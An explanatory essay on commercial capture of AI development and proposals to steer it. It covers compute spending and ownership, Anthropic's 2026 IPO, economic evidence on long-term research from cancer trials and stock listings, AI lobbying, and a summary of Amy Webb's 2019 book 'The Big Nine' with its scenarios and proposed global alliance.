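# Strategies for steering AI development away from short-term commercial interests

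## What commercial capture of AI means

Commercial capture of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when the financial interests of a few companies determine what the technology does, what researchers study and how governments regulate it. A related worry is short-termism, which means giving early returns more weight than their value to society justifies. Both concern the direction of technological change, meaning which inventions people make and for whom, rather than its speed. Steering is deliberate action to change that direction. Proposals for steering AI include taxes and prizes that change what is profitable, AI as a public service, joint international projects, and changes to the companies themselves.

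AI development is commercially captured when revenue is the only thing that counts, so that applications with large social value but no paying customers do not get built, or rules the public needs do not get written. The term is a criticism, and it does not apply to a company merely for selling software people want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and much of that is presumably evidence that customers find the product useful. How often capture happens in AI is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on who is in a position to decide.

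### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. To make one, a company first gathers data, including text, computer code and images, which it collects from the web, licenses from publishers or commissions from specialists. A training program then runs through the data on many thousands of specialised chips. It has the model predict the next fragment of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The parameters, also called weights, are the very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Further training, using human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check, enables the model to follow instructions and carry out long pieces of work. Staff design each stage and run many smaller experiments before they commit to a final run. Once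 the model is on sale, the company needs chips again to run it for users, which engineers call inference. The chips and data centres used for all this work are called compute.

AI developers spend most of their money on compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and training compute, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. These figures are somewhat speculative because they are based on press reports of the company's projections. Firmer figures come from Minimax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Each spent a little over $300 million in the part of 2025 that its accounts cover, and compute made up 57% of the total at Minimax and 62% at Z.ai.

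Computing costs at the leading AI companies are rising very fast. Anthropic paid $433 million for computing in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a newcomer that wanted to own its hardware would need about $38 billion up front for a typical one-gigawatt data centre. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

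Following the best AI laboratory at a distance is far cheaper than keeping up with it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An organisation with a modest budget can therefore soon have roughly what the best laboratory had last year. Keeping up requires rapidly growing spending; Anthropic's compute bill, for example, has grown about fourfold a year. This is why so few organisations can make a frontier model, even though much of the method is public.

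### Who decides in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the best-known AI models, rent nearly all of their compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

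Four of those owners plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of them no longer earn enough to cover such spending. In the third quarter, three of the four had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the season's results.

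| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Not all of the spending is on AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's plan, which compares with $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites. Alphabet's outflow for the quarter also included a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and a build-up of unsold chips.

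On its face, the table suggests the opposite of short-termism, since these companies are spending now for returns that may take years. 王 cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that cash flows across six such firms will recover only around 2029. But the figures also show a growing need to earn the money back. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported its results, the steepest one-day fall since the company listed, and an industry analyst in the same article says that investors used to reward the size of the spending but now look at what it earns. A company in that position has less room for projects that nobody will pay for, though only evidence on research can show how much this affects the research companies do.

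Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 shows the same need at a company that rents its computing. It was the largest initial public offering on record, ahead of the roughly $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June, and Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The $81 billion given in news reports covered only the base offering. Including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, the sale raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to seven businesses, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. Several of the seven supply Anthropic's computing, either directly or through another company.

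*Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that leases and other deals oblige Anthropic to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. The two share sales raised about 13% of the $900 billion. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more investors.

Buying shares in Anthropic does not give investors control of the company. A single founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and the suppliers' shares carry almost none, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But competition also constrains the people who hold the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core business plan to be AI that improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it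 will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If that is right, competition could force the founders to pursue this plan even if they held every vote.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are one large exception to the closed circle, and the best of them are not far behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This gap grows daily until the next release (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November), and the measure excludes models that laboratories have built but not released.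 The lag also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months, based on the length of task that a model can complete.

A gap of a few months weakens the claim that a handful of firms control what others may do with AI, but it does much less to weaken the claim that they control what gets made. Moonshot and Amazon are companies too, and they chose what to train their models for. An outsider cannot simply repeat that training with other aims. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that open source in the full sense means releasing the training data and code along with the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the description of its data that the standard definition of open source requires.

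### What companies can capture

Commercial interests capture AI most directly through the choice of what to build. Meta earns its return on AI mainly through more efficient advertising, as 王 points out, and unlike the other three, it does not sell computing power. So much engineering goes into advertising because Meta can charge for it, though better advertising is also worth something to advertisers and perhaps to some of the people who see it. Meta also spends heavily on models and agents that do not yet make money, so the capture is partial.

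A research agenda determines which products will be possible later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs. University departments can't run experiments at that scale, so only companies can study the questions that require them, and the companies choose which questions to study, if any. *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer on public AI by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, says that corporate actors have traditionally underserved researchers and public-interest projects. The short briefing gives no data for this claim, but it is what one would expect from the way compute is distributed.

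Companies can also capture public policy. This includes regulatory capture, where rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to regulate, but subsidies and planning decisions can be captured too. Texas and Georgia have offered incentives for data centres. Such incentives aren't necessarily capture, since a state may judge correctly that it gains from the construction. They would be capture if the industry's interest had decided the matter regardless of what the state stood to gain. Capture of this kind can be undone. Ortutay reported that in November 2026 both states elected governors who had vowed to stop new building.

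Finally, a supplier can capture its users, including governments, by becoming too hard to leave. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says the company must become so deeply integrated into client firms that switching would be almost impossible. Investors call this a moat. It leaves a hospital or ministry with little choice but to accept the supplier's later decisions on price, access or permitted use. A central point of *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) is that public bodies trying to build an alternative need the dominant firms' products to do it. Anthropic is itself dependent in this way, since nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it.

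One of these kinds of capture can occur without the others. A country might have honest regulators and still run its tax office on a system it cannot replace. Open weights greatly reduce dependence on a supplier but hardly affect commercial control of the research agenda. So a proposal that addresses one kind of capture should not get credit for addressing the others.

### Steering, slowing and sharing out

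Public debate about AI tends to confuse steering with three other aims. Suppose a company can build either a better system for targeting advertisements or a tool that diagnoses disease in a cassava plant from a photograph. The company expects to earn more from advertising, so it builds the advertising system. The cassava tool does exist, and Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa using one on their phones without a signal.

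Slowing AI development delays the advertising system. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. There may be excellent reasons to do so, but a slower industry with the same customers will tend to build the same things.

Redistribution leaves the advertising system in place and sends some of the profit elsewhere. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). These gifts change who benefits from what the company sells, but they would change what anyone builds only if the recipients spent the money on building something different.

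Safety rules require the advertising system to pass certain tests before or after release. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. These evaluators can find that a model is dangerous, but their job doesn't include saying that the company should have made something else.

Steering means getting the cassava tool built, whether through a prize, a public laboratory, a purchase order or a change in the company's purpose. In practice, it overlaps with redistribution and safety regulation. A tax on advertising revenue redistributes money but also makes it less attractive to build products for advertising, and a safety rule that is expensive for one kind of product pushes developers towards another. A measure counts as steering if it changes which inventions get made, even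 if that was not its aim.

This definition does not imply that steering is good. Governments can also steer AI towards ends as narrow as any company's, for example by funding only surveillance tools. Schneier and colleagues offer the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, as a precedent for public investment. It is a fair precedent, but the money came from the American defence department's research agency, which can also pay for weapons. Elected governments have short-term interests too. A governor can announce a data centre within a single term, while a research programme may need ten years of steady funding from people who will not be in office to see the result. The elections in Texas and Georgia can be read as the public taking back a decision from an industry, but they also meant that anyone planning around those states' policies had to plan again after one vote.

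## Do commercial incentives push AI in the wrong direction?

The case for steering AI has four premises:

1. AI could develop in several directions.
2. The direction that pays a company soonest is not the best one for society.
3. Competition between companies does not correct the difference.
4. The companies that choose the direction also shape public policy, so the correction must come from outside the industry.

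The argument that commercial incentives push AI in the wrong direction depends on several claims, and refuting any one of them would defeat it. The best evidence for the argument comes from drug research and the stock market, where economists have decades of data. The evidence from AI itself consists mostly of examples, and some of the most impressive recent ones count against the argument.

### Whether AI has more than one direction

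*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI tools that would help an airline maintain its aircraft cheaply and reliably. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to give an untrained worker step-by-step directions. The other analyses the photographs and diagnostic data that a qualified mechanic uploads, recommends tests and repairs, and generates practice cases for training. Either might save the airline money, but the hard-hat tool makes the mechanic's expertise unnecessary. The second tool makes that expertise more valuable, which is the paper's criterion for calling a technology pro-worker.

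Some tools of this kind already exist. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts text to speech and speech to text, so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These couriers had completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. The chatbot closed the gap in reviews. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe an assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest that explains tasks and checks the results. They guess that its technology differs little from that of Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, and they attribute the difference in how the two are used to what each employer wants.

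If that guess is right, the premise is fairly safe for products but less so for the models underneath them, because developers can put a general-purpose model to many uses. Training does favour some uses, however. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A public laboratory would face the same difficulty, so some of AI's present direction has a technical rather than a commercial cause.

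Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, warn against treating the present form of AI as inevitable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that companies define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work", and leaked documents described an arrangement that required OpenAI to generate $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Defining a research goal by a profit target is a clear case of commercial influence on research, although a contract clause doesn't necessarily determine what researchers do each day.

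### A choice between two projects

Suppose a company has the staff and chips for only one of two projects, which cost the same. Project A returns 110 after one year, and project B returns 200 after eight. The company requires a return of 15% a year, so it calculates what each return is worth today by dividing it by 1.15 once for every year of waiting. A government might use a rate of 3% on society's behalf.

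| Project | Return | Value today at 15% (company) | Value today at 3% (society) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 110 after one year | 96 | 107 |
| B | 200 after eight years | 65 | 158 |

The company picks A, but a subsidy for B worth about 30 today would change its choice. Society would gain about 51 from the switch, minus the cost of raising the money. The company would choose B without a subsidy if its discount rate were below about 8.9%, or if B took five years instead of eight, since B would then be worth about 99.

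Investors ask for a return as high as 15% partly because projects fail, so the rate alone doesn't prove that they are impatient. Society should care about failure too. If A is certain to work and B has less than about a 68% chance of working, A is the better choice even at a 3% discount rate. Advocates of steering therefore have to show that companies discount the future more than the risk warrants, or that distant returns are worth less to companies than to everyone else for some other reason.

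The example assumes that the company collects the whole return, but rivals may copy its product soon after it appears. In AI this can happen fast, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A company that expects to be copied has good reason to prefer projects that pay off before then, even if its managers are patient.

### Missing research on cancer

Economists can rarely observe the projects that companies decide against, but *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found a way to estimate how many there are in cancer research. A company usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes less time when the patients are close to death. For example, a company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early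 prostate cancer.

In their model, a company develops a drug if the drug's yearly profit, multiplied by the discounted number of years of monopoly, covers the cost. Society would want the drug if its yearly social value, multiplied by the discounted number of years it is useful, covers the same cost. A long wait before the drug reaches the market reduces the company's total faster than society's, for two reasons. The company may discount the future too heavily. Also, drug companies file for patents before trials begin, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of monopoly.

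The patent effect alone can be large, so a company may neglect distant projects even if it is exactly as patient as society. For such a company, and a drug that never goes out of date, the monopoly covers a share of the drug's discounted useful life equal to 1 − δ^(P − T), where P is the length of the patent in years, T is the wait in years, and δ is the value today of one unit a year from now. At a 3% discount rate, the share is about 39% for a three-year wait and 6% for an 18-year wait.

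To test this, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. They grouped the data into 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, and used five-year survival as a stand-in for the wait for trial results. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom survived five years. Roughly 6,000 were for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long, and only about 500 were aimed at prevention. Across the groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher went with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for market size made little difference.

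An innocent explanation for this pattern is that early cancers may offer scientists less to work on. Budish and colleagues tested this explanation using surrogate endpoints, early signs that regulators accept in place of survival. For leukaemias and other blood cancers, American regulators accept measures such as blood cell counts, so a trial can be short even if the patients live long. Among blood cancers, higher survival was not associated with less research. Blood cancers also don't seem to be simply easier to study, because those with low survival attracted about as many trials as other cancers with low survival.

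The surrogate test shows that waiting deters research, but it does not show that companies are less willing to wait than they should be, because society also prefers quick results. To test that, Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate ten percentage points higher went with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and private trials fell by a further 4.4%. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted longer than 20 years, and the public paid for all of them except six that probably have mistyped dates. Of the six drugs regulators had approved for preventing cancer, four relied on surrogate endpoints and two on publicly funded trials. About half of the trials in the registry name no sponsor, which weakens the comparison.

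Using survival gains in blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, Budish and colleagues calculated that five-year survival in other cancers would have been 13 percentage points higher on average if their trials had been as quick as those for blood cancers. Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone would have gained about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate also overstates the market's failure, because it includes the benefit that anyone, public or private, would get from faster trials.

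This is strong evidence that private research can neglect valuable projects because they take a long time, but it does not separate the effect of impatience from that of patent terms running during development. It also applies only partly to AI, because a software company can go from idea to sale in months, so most AI products face no such wait. The neglect should fall on uses whose benefits take years to prove, such as a tutoring system meant to improve pupils' adult lives or a tool for preventing disease.

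### What happens when a company sells shares to the public

Stock markets are often suspected of encouraging short-termism, and Anthropic joined one in November 2026. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studied how listing affects research by comparing companies that filed to list and completed the listing with companies that filed and then withdrew. Comparing a company before and after it lists would be misleading, because companies tend to list after a breakthrough and would probably have become less inventive anyway.

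Companies that withdraw a planned share sale may differ from those that complete it, so Bernstein used chance movements in the stock market to compare them. A company is more likely to withdraw if the NASDAQ index falls in the two months after it files. Those movements should otherwise have little to do with its inventions over the next five years, and Bernstein found that similar movements outside the sale period had no effect on them. He found that going public reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40%, as measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. Key inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less original work.

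The companies partly made up for this by buying inventions. Within five years, almost a third of the patents in their portfolios came from acquiring other firms, and these were better than their own. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) noted that Google had bought 100 companies since listing in 2004. So the novelty may have moved to start-ups rather than disappeared. Bernstein also considers the possibility that listed companies sensibly concentrate on selling what they have invented because they now have the money to do so.

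It is hard to say what this predicts for AI, because the companies in the study filed to go public between 1985 and 2003 and none had computing costs close to Anthropic's. In industries that depend on outside finance, as AI does, economists who matched listed companies with similar private ones have found better patents at the listed companies. An earlier draft of the study, Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2011), found a smaller loss of novelty where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters. Meta plans a new class of non-voting stock to raise cash while protecting Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Bernstein's evidence suggests that both companies should face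 less pressure than an ordinary listed company.

### Why competition might not correct the choice

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why selling pro-worker tools may not be profitable, even if the tools raise productivity. One is that managers may want technology that weakens a union or makes well-paid staff replaceable, even if it lowers total output. Suppose a product earns 100, of which skilled workers receive 40 and shareholders 60. A machine that cuts earnings to 95 and the wage bill to 30 leaves shareholders with 65, so the managers may buy it. The economists cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

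Developers then build what those buyers want. They also face path dependence, meaning that past investment tends to make further investment in the same direction more profitable. A company with products, sales staff and customers for automation software earns more from the next automation product than from starting again, and it may fear that a pro-worker product would take sales from the old one. Start-ups face the same pressure if they build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. Bernstein found that listed companies buy innovations from outside, which gives inventors a reason to try something new, but also a reason to build what a large company will want to buy.

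The last cause Acemoglu and colleagues identify is ideology. They believe the field of AI has always prized machines that can outthink people, and that this ideal directs money and effort towards replacing workers. They may well be right, but ideology fits awkwardly into an argument about commercial incentives. Researchers who wanted AGI for its own sake would also pursue it in a government laboratory, and a subsidy that changed which work is profitable would not necessarily change their minds.

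Acemoglu and colleagues say that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how far AI development favours automation, and they call their evidence that it does "anecdotal". They also allow that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible, and that the market could catch up in the longer run. Their account lists plausible mechanisms but, unlike Budish and colleagues' work on cancer, does not try to measure how far AI development departs from what would be best. Acemoglu and colleagues still consider this account sufficient to justify nine policy directions.

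*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that competition, profit and speed are misaligned with safety, ethics and sustainability, and that we cannot expect an economy aimed at endless growth to produce AI with better aims. If so, correcting a few prices would achieve little. The paper also argues that building AGI in such an economy would train the AI itself to pursue exponential growth, but this does not follow. Commercial pressure affects which tasks developers train a model on, which is a good reason for concern, but a model does not acquire an economy's goals merely because a company in that economy made it.

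### Who controls research and who influences policy

Companies can influence the direction of AI without lobbying if they employ the people and hold the information that independent research needs. Fletcher and Khan describe an insular community of developers and trace how staff move between laboratories. Ben Mann, for example, was an engineer at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Because of this movement, competing companies may offer less variety of ideas than one would expect from how many there are. But staff can also bring dissenting ideas to a new company, so their movement alone does not show that the ideas are uniform.

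The evidence that commercial incentives restrict outsiders' access to information is more direct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers, which is an ordinary commercial reason and perhaps also a reasonable safety precaution. As a result, outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on a question that matters to every government.

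OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Wei and others published an interview study of regulatory capture in AI in 2024, before much of this growth.

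Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs. Meta spent the most among them in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to previous years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million (Financial Times figures, cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was outspending Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first-quarter total for eleven companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

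These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 was about 0.02% of its revenue for that period, so cost will hardly stop companies from lobbying far more. Lobbying reports also leave out election spending. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes political funds, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that entered the 2026 congressional elections to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them.

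Spending on influence does not guarantee it, and companies do not all want the same rules. An advocate of AI safety told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them meant to reduce harm. The elections in Texas and Georgia also went against the data-centre industry. The evidence shows that efforts to shape policy are growing fast, but it shows much less about how often they succeed. That may be enough for the overall argument, because if companies are among the most vocal about the rules for their own products, it would be unwise to leave it to them to correct the direction of AI development, even if some give good advice.

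### Long bets and public goods

The word "soonest" is the weakest part of the argument, because the companies' spending on data centres counts against it. Meta, for example, nearly doubled its capital spending in a year (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). A company that applied the rule in the example above and wanted its money back within a year would not spend like this.

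A better version of the premise is about who receives the return rather than when it comes. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would pay for it, however patient its owners, because nobody can charge people for knowing the answer. They cite estimates that drug companies capture only 2–20% of the social value of their inventions. Similarly, an AI company may wait ten years for a product that replaces expensive labour, because employers will pay for it, but ignore a cheap tool that would benefit people who can't pay for it. This version is consistent with the evidence on capital spending, but it implies that "short-termism" is a poor name for the problem and that longer-term investors would not solve it.

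Commercial laboratories have nevertheless produced things that anyone can use, even though they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

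These are serious counter-examples to the claim that companies build only what they can sell. Companies have other reasons to do such work, including reputation, recruitment and showing what their models can do. But they can occasionally produce public goods and still produce too few, just as private companies ran many useful cancer trials while neglecting prevention.

Both cases also offer quick feedback. A forecaster knows within days whether the storm went where the model predicted, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Blood counts gave leukaemia researchers similarly quick feedback. Commercial laboratories may therefore supply public goods fairly well when success can be verified quickly and easily, and poorly otherwise. A few examples can't establish this, but they suggest that a government could sometimes redirect private research by creating a trusted early measure of success,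 without paying for the research itself.

### If AGI is close

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider whether companies might neglect pro-worker tools because they expect AGI to make such tools obsolete within a few years. In February 2026 the economists were sceptical that AGI was "anywhere close to imminent", but METR's measurements since then make this view harder to sustain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

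According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Models do worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Acemoglu and colleagues consider near-flawless performance necessary before a company can hand work over entirely, and finishing a task half the time is well below that. Their case for tools that assist a skilled person still holds for much present work, but they cannot rely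 on AI staying unreliable for long.

An early AGI would make some plans for steering AI pointless and others urgent. A programme to build better assistants for mechanics might finish after the airline had stopped needing mechanics. If AI speeds up research, it could also shorten some long projects enough for companies to want them, as with project B once its wait falls from eight years to five. It would shorten the 18-year trial in early prostate cancer less, because the researchers were waiting to see how long the patients lived.

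## What a strategic roadmap contains, and Amy Webb's plan of 2019

A plan for changing the direction of AI can be right about the problem and still have no prospect of working. A strategic roadmap is a plan with five parts:

1. A diagnosis of what causes the problem.
2. Actors who have both the power and a reason to act.
3. Means, such as a law, a budget or a purchase, that would affect the cause.
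4. An order of steps, with some idea of how long each one takes.
5. Signs of failure that tell the planners when to change course.

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a phone tool like the one for cassava, but for millet. Its officials conclude that no company has made one because the farmers can't pay. The ministry has the budget to act, and a reason to, because it depends on rural voters. It promises to buy the tool for every farmer if a developer reaches a set accuracy. Before that, its staff photograph thousands of diseased plants, because nobody could train the model without the pictures. If fewer than a tenth of the farmers use the tool after two seasons, the ministry stops paying.

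Other kinds of document lack some of these parts. A forecast describes what will probably happen and doesn't need anyone to act on it. A statement of principles describes a good outcome but not how to reach it. A list of demands may contain excellent measures without explaining why the people who could adopt them would do so. The "Stanford letter", as described in Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, concludes that governments and industry must start building incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. That conclusion is general enough to be a statement of principles. Such statements can still be useful because people who disagree about means can sign them together.

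### Webb's diagnosis

Amy Webb, a futurist who teaches strategic foresight at New York University, wrote an early and full plan to counter short-term commercial control of AI. Her book *The Big Nine* (2019) describes how nine companies came to dominate the field, sets out scenarios for the next fifty years, and ends with recommendations for governments, companies and readers.

Six of the nine companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) are American, and their shareholders expect new products soon. The other three, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, are Chinese and have to follow their government's long-term plans. Webb blames the companies' incentives, not greed among their leaders, whom she credits with "a profound sense of altruism" in a passage quoted in TechTalks' *The future of AI depends on 9 companies*. She told MPR News (2019) that the market rewards competition and not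 collaboration, so that "speed is prioritized over safety". As an example, she says in PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book* (2019) that investors were alarmed when Google disclosed how much it was spending on research and development.

Webb also blames the similar backgrounds of the people who build AI, which she thinks keep them from seeing some of the harm their products do. Relieving the pressure from investors would not remove this cause, because a company with patient shareholders could still recruit everyone from the same few universities.

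### Three scenarios

Webb explained in HuffPost's *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?* that the optimistic scenario follows if people make the best available decisions, the pragmatic one if they keep to the status quo, and the catastrophic one if they ignore the evidence. The fullest summary comes from ProSPER, a group at Washington University in St. Louis that read the book together in 2022.

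In the optimistic scenario, the United States adopts a national AI strategy, the six companies make their systems work together, and allied countries form a Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation (GAIA). People own their "personal data records", which combine data on their purchases, health, school results and much else. China's economy becomes unstable, and the country gives up its authoritarian agenda to join GAIA. The alliance later limits how fast AI can improve itself.

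In the pragmatic scenario, the companies keep competing and make only small repairs. Their systems don't work together, so a person whose data one company holds struggles to use health care or banking tied to another. China exploits the companies' poor security to take control of American devices. In the catastrophic scenario, American companies score and rank their customers. It ends when a Chinese AI kills the population of the United States and its allies through the medical nanorobots in their bodies.

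Webb told HuffPost that the two worse scenarios were more likely than the optimistic one. But the scenarios don't really test her diagnosis that shareholders are too impatient. As ProSPER observed, all three are essentially about a cold war between the United States and China, so they don't show how much harm would remain if shareholders became patient and the rivalry continued.

### The Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation

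GAIA is the centre of the plan. Its members would include countries and the large technology companies, and its staff would include AI researchers, economists, sociologists and political scientists. In the optimistic scenario, the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan lead it. Webb thought China was unlikely to join but wanted to invite its leaders and its three companies, according to the chapter notes in Principus' *The Big Nine*.

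In Voices in AI's *Episode 94*, Webb compared GAIA to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear programmes. GAIA would set and enforce standards, audit companies, look for security weaknesses, remove bias from training data and persuade companies to make their systems compatible. In Silicon Republic's *Futurist Amy Webb envisions how AI technology could go off the rails* (2019), she added that GAIA would test advanced systems before commercial release.

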